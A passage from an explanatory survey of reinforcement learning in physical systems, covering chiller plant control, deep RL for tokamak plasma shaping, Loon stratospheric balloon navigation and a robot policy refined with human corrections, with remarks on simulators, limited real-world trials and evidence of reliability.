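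Later work addresses some of these gaps. Some of the same researchers have started to build simulators of cooling plants, and *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares the two approaches in residential heating and cooling. According to *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026), tests on a single room or floor can be misleading because neighboring spaces may provide some of the heating or cooling. This is less of a concern for Luo and colleagues, who measured the energy use of whole chiller plants.

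### Shaping plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is an experimental fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave et al., 2022) describes a policy trained for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The policy sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

On TCV, the limiting resource was the number of real attempts. A plasma pulse lasts up to three seconds, and the machine then needs about 15 minutes to cool down. One pulse can provide 30,000 steps, but those steps are closely related, and a poor policy loses the plasma almost immediately.

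A physics simulator removed that shortage. The researchers used an actor-critic method to train a policy in the simulator, then ran it on TCV without further training. They used penalties and ended training episodes early to keep the policy away from conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. The policy produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. In one test, the average error was under 1 percent for the plasma current and under 1 centimeter for the shape.

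The checks lead to the same method, but for familiar plasma shapes they would have favored conventional control, which already handled those shapes. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the learned controllers still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional feedback control. Their improvements reduced shape errors by up to 65 percent in simulation, and they tested the new controllers on the TCV tokamak.

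*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo et al., 2024) used a different method for another plasma problem, avoiding a disruptive instability. It fitted a model to records from DIII-D, an American tokamak, and used the model to train a controller.

### Keeping balloons in place

Alphabet's Loon balloons provided internet access from the stratosphere. They had no engines, but they could rise or sink to reach a wind blowing in a useful direction. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare et al., 2020) describes a controller trained to keep a balloon within 50 kilometers of a chosen location. The controller made a decision every three minutes, so one balloon would take 5.7 years to collect data from a million decisions.

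Limited real-world interaction was the main constraint on training Loon's balloon controller, but the problem was unusually easy to simulate because a balloon does not change the wind. The researchers could therefore replay historical wind data for any sequence of ascents and descents. They added random variation to represent details missing from the data, then trained a version of Q-learning in the simulator. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, balloons with the learned controller stayed in range 79 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Loon's conventional controller.

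The checks would have recommended the same method. The conventional controller already worked fairly well, so the main question was whether a gain of seven percentage points justified the effort. Alphabet announced in January 2021 that it was closing Loon, which ended the controller's commercial use. Researchers later released the Balloon Learning Environment, an open-source simulator based on this work.

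### Robots that learn from corrections

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π∗0.6, a policy that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. Its tasks include folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Cloth and liquids are hard to simulate, and each real attempt takes robot time and human supervision, so real attempts were the limiting resource.

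Physical Intelligence first trained the policy on recorded data with offline reinforcement learning. The robots then practiced each task, and a person took over by remote control when something went wrong. A critic estimated how far each moment was from successful completion, and the company labeled each action by whether it improved on that estimate. The policy learned to produce actions for either label, and at deployment it always received the label for better actions. This resembles Decision Transformer, but comparing each action with the critic's estimate reduces the influence of luck.

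Physical Intelligence reports that on some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In one demonstration, a robot made espresso for 13 hours.

This matches the table's recommendation for problems with logged data and limited interaction later, which is offline learning followed by fine-tuning. The approach suits these tasks because a spilled coffee or a badly folded shirt does little harm. The 13-hour demonstration would not be enough evidence for a task with irreversible failures. If the robot made a drink every three minutes, it would make 260 in that time, and even 260 drinks without a failure would show only that its failure rate was below about 1.2 percent.
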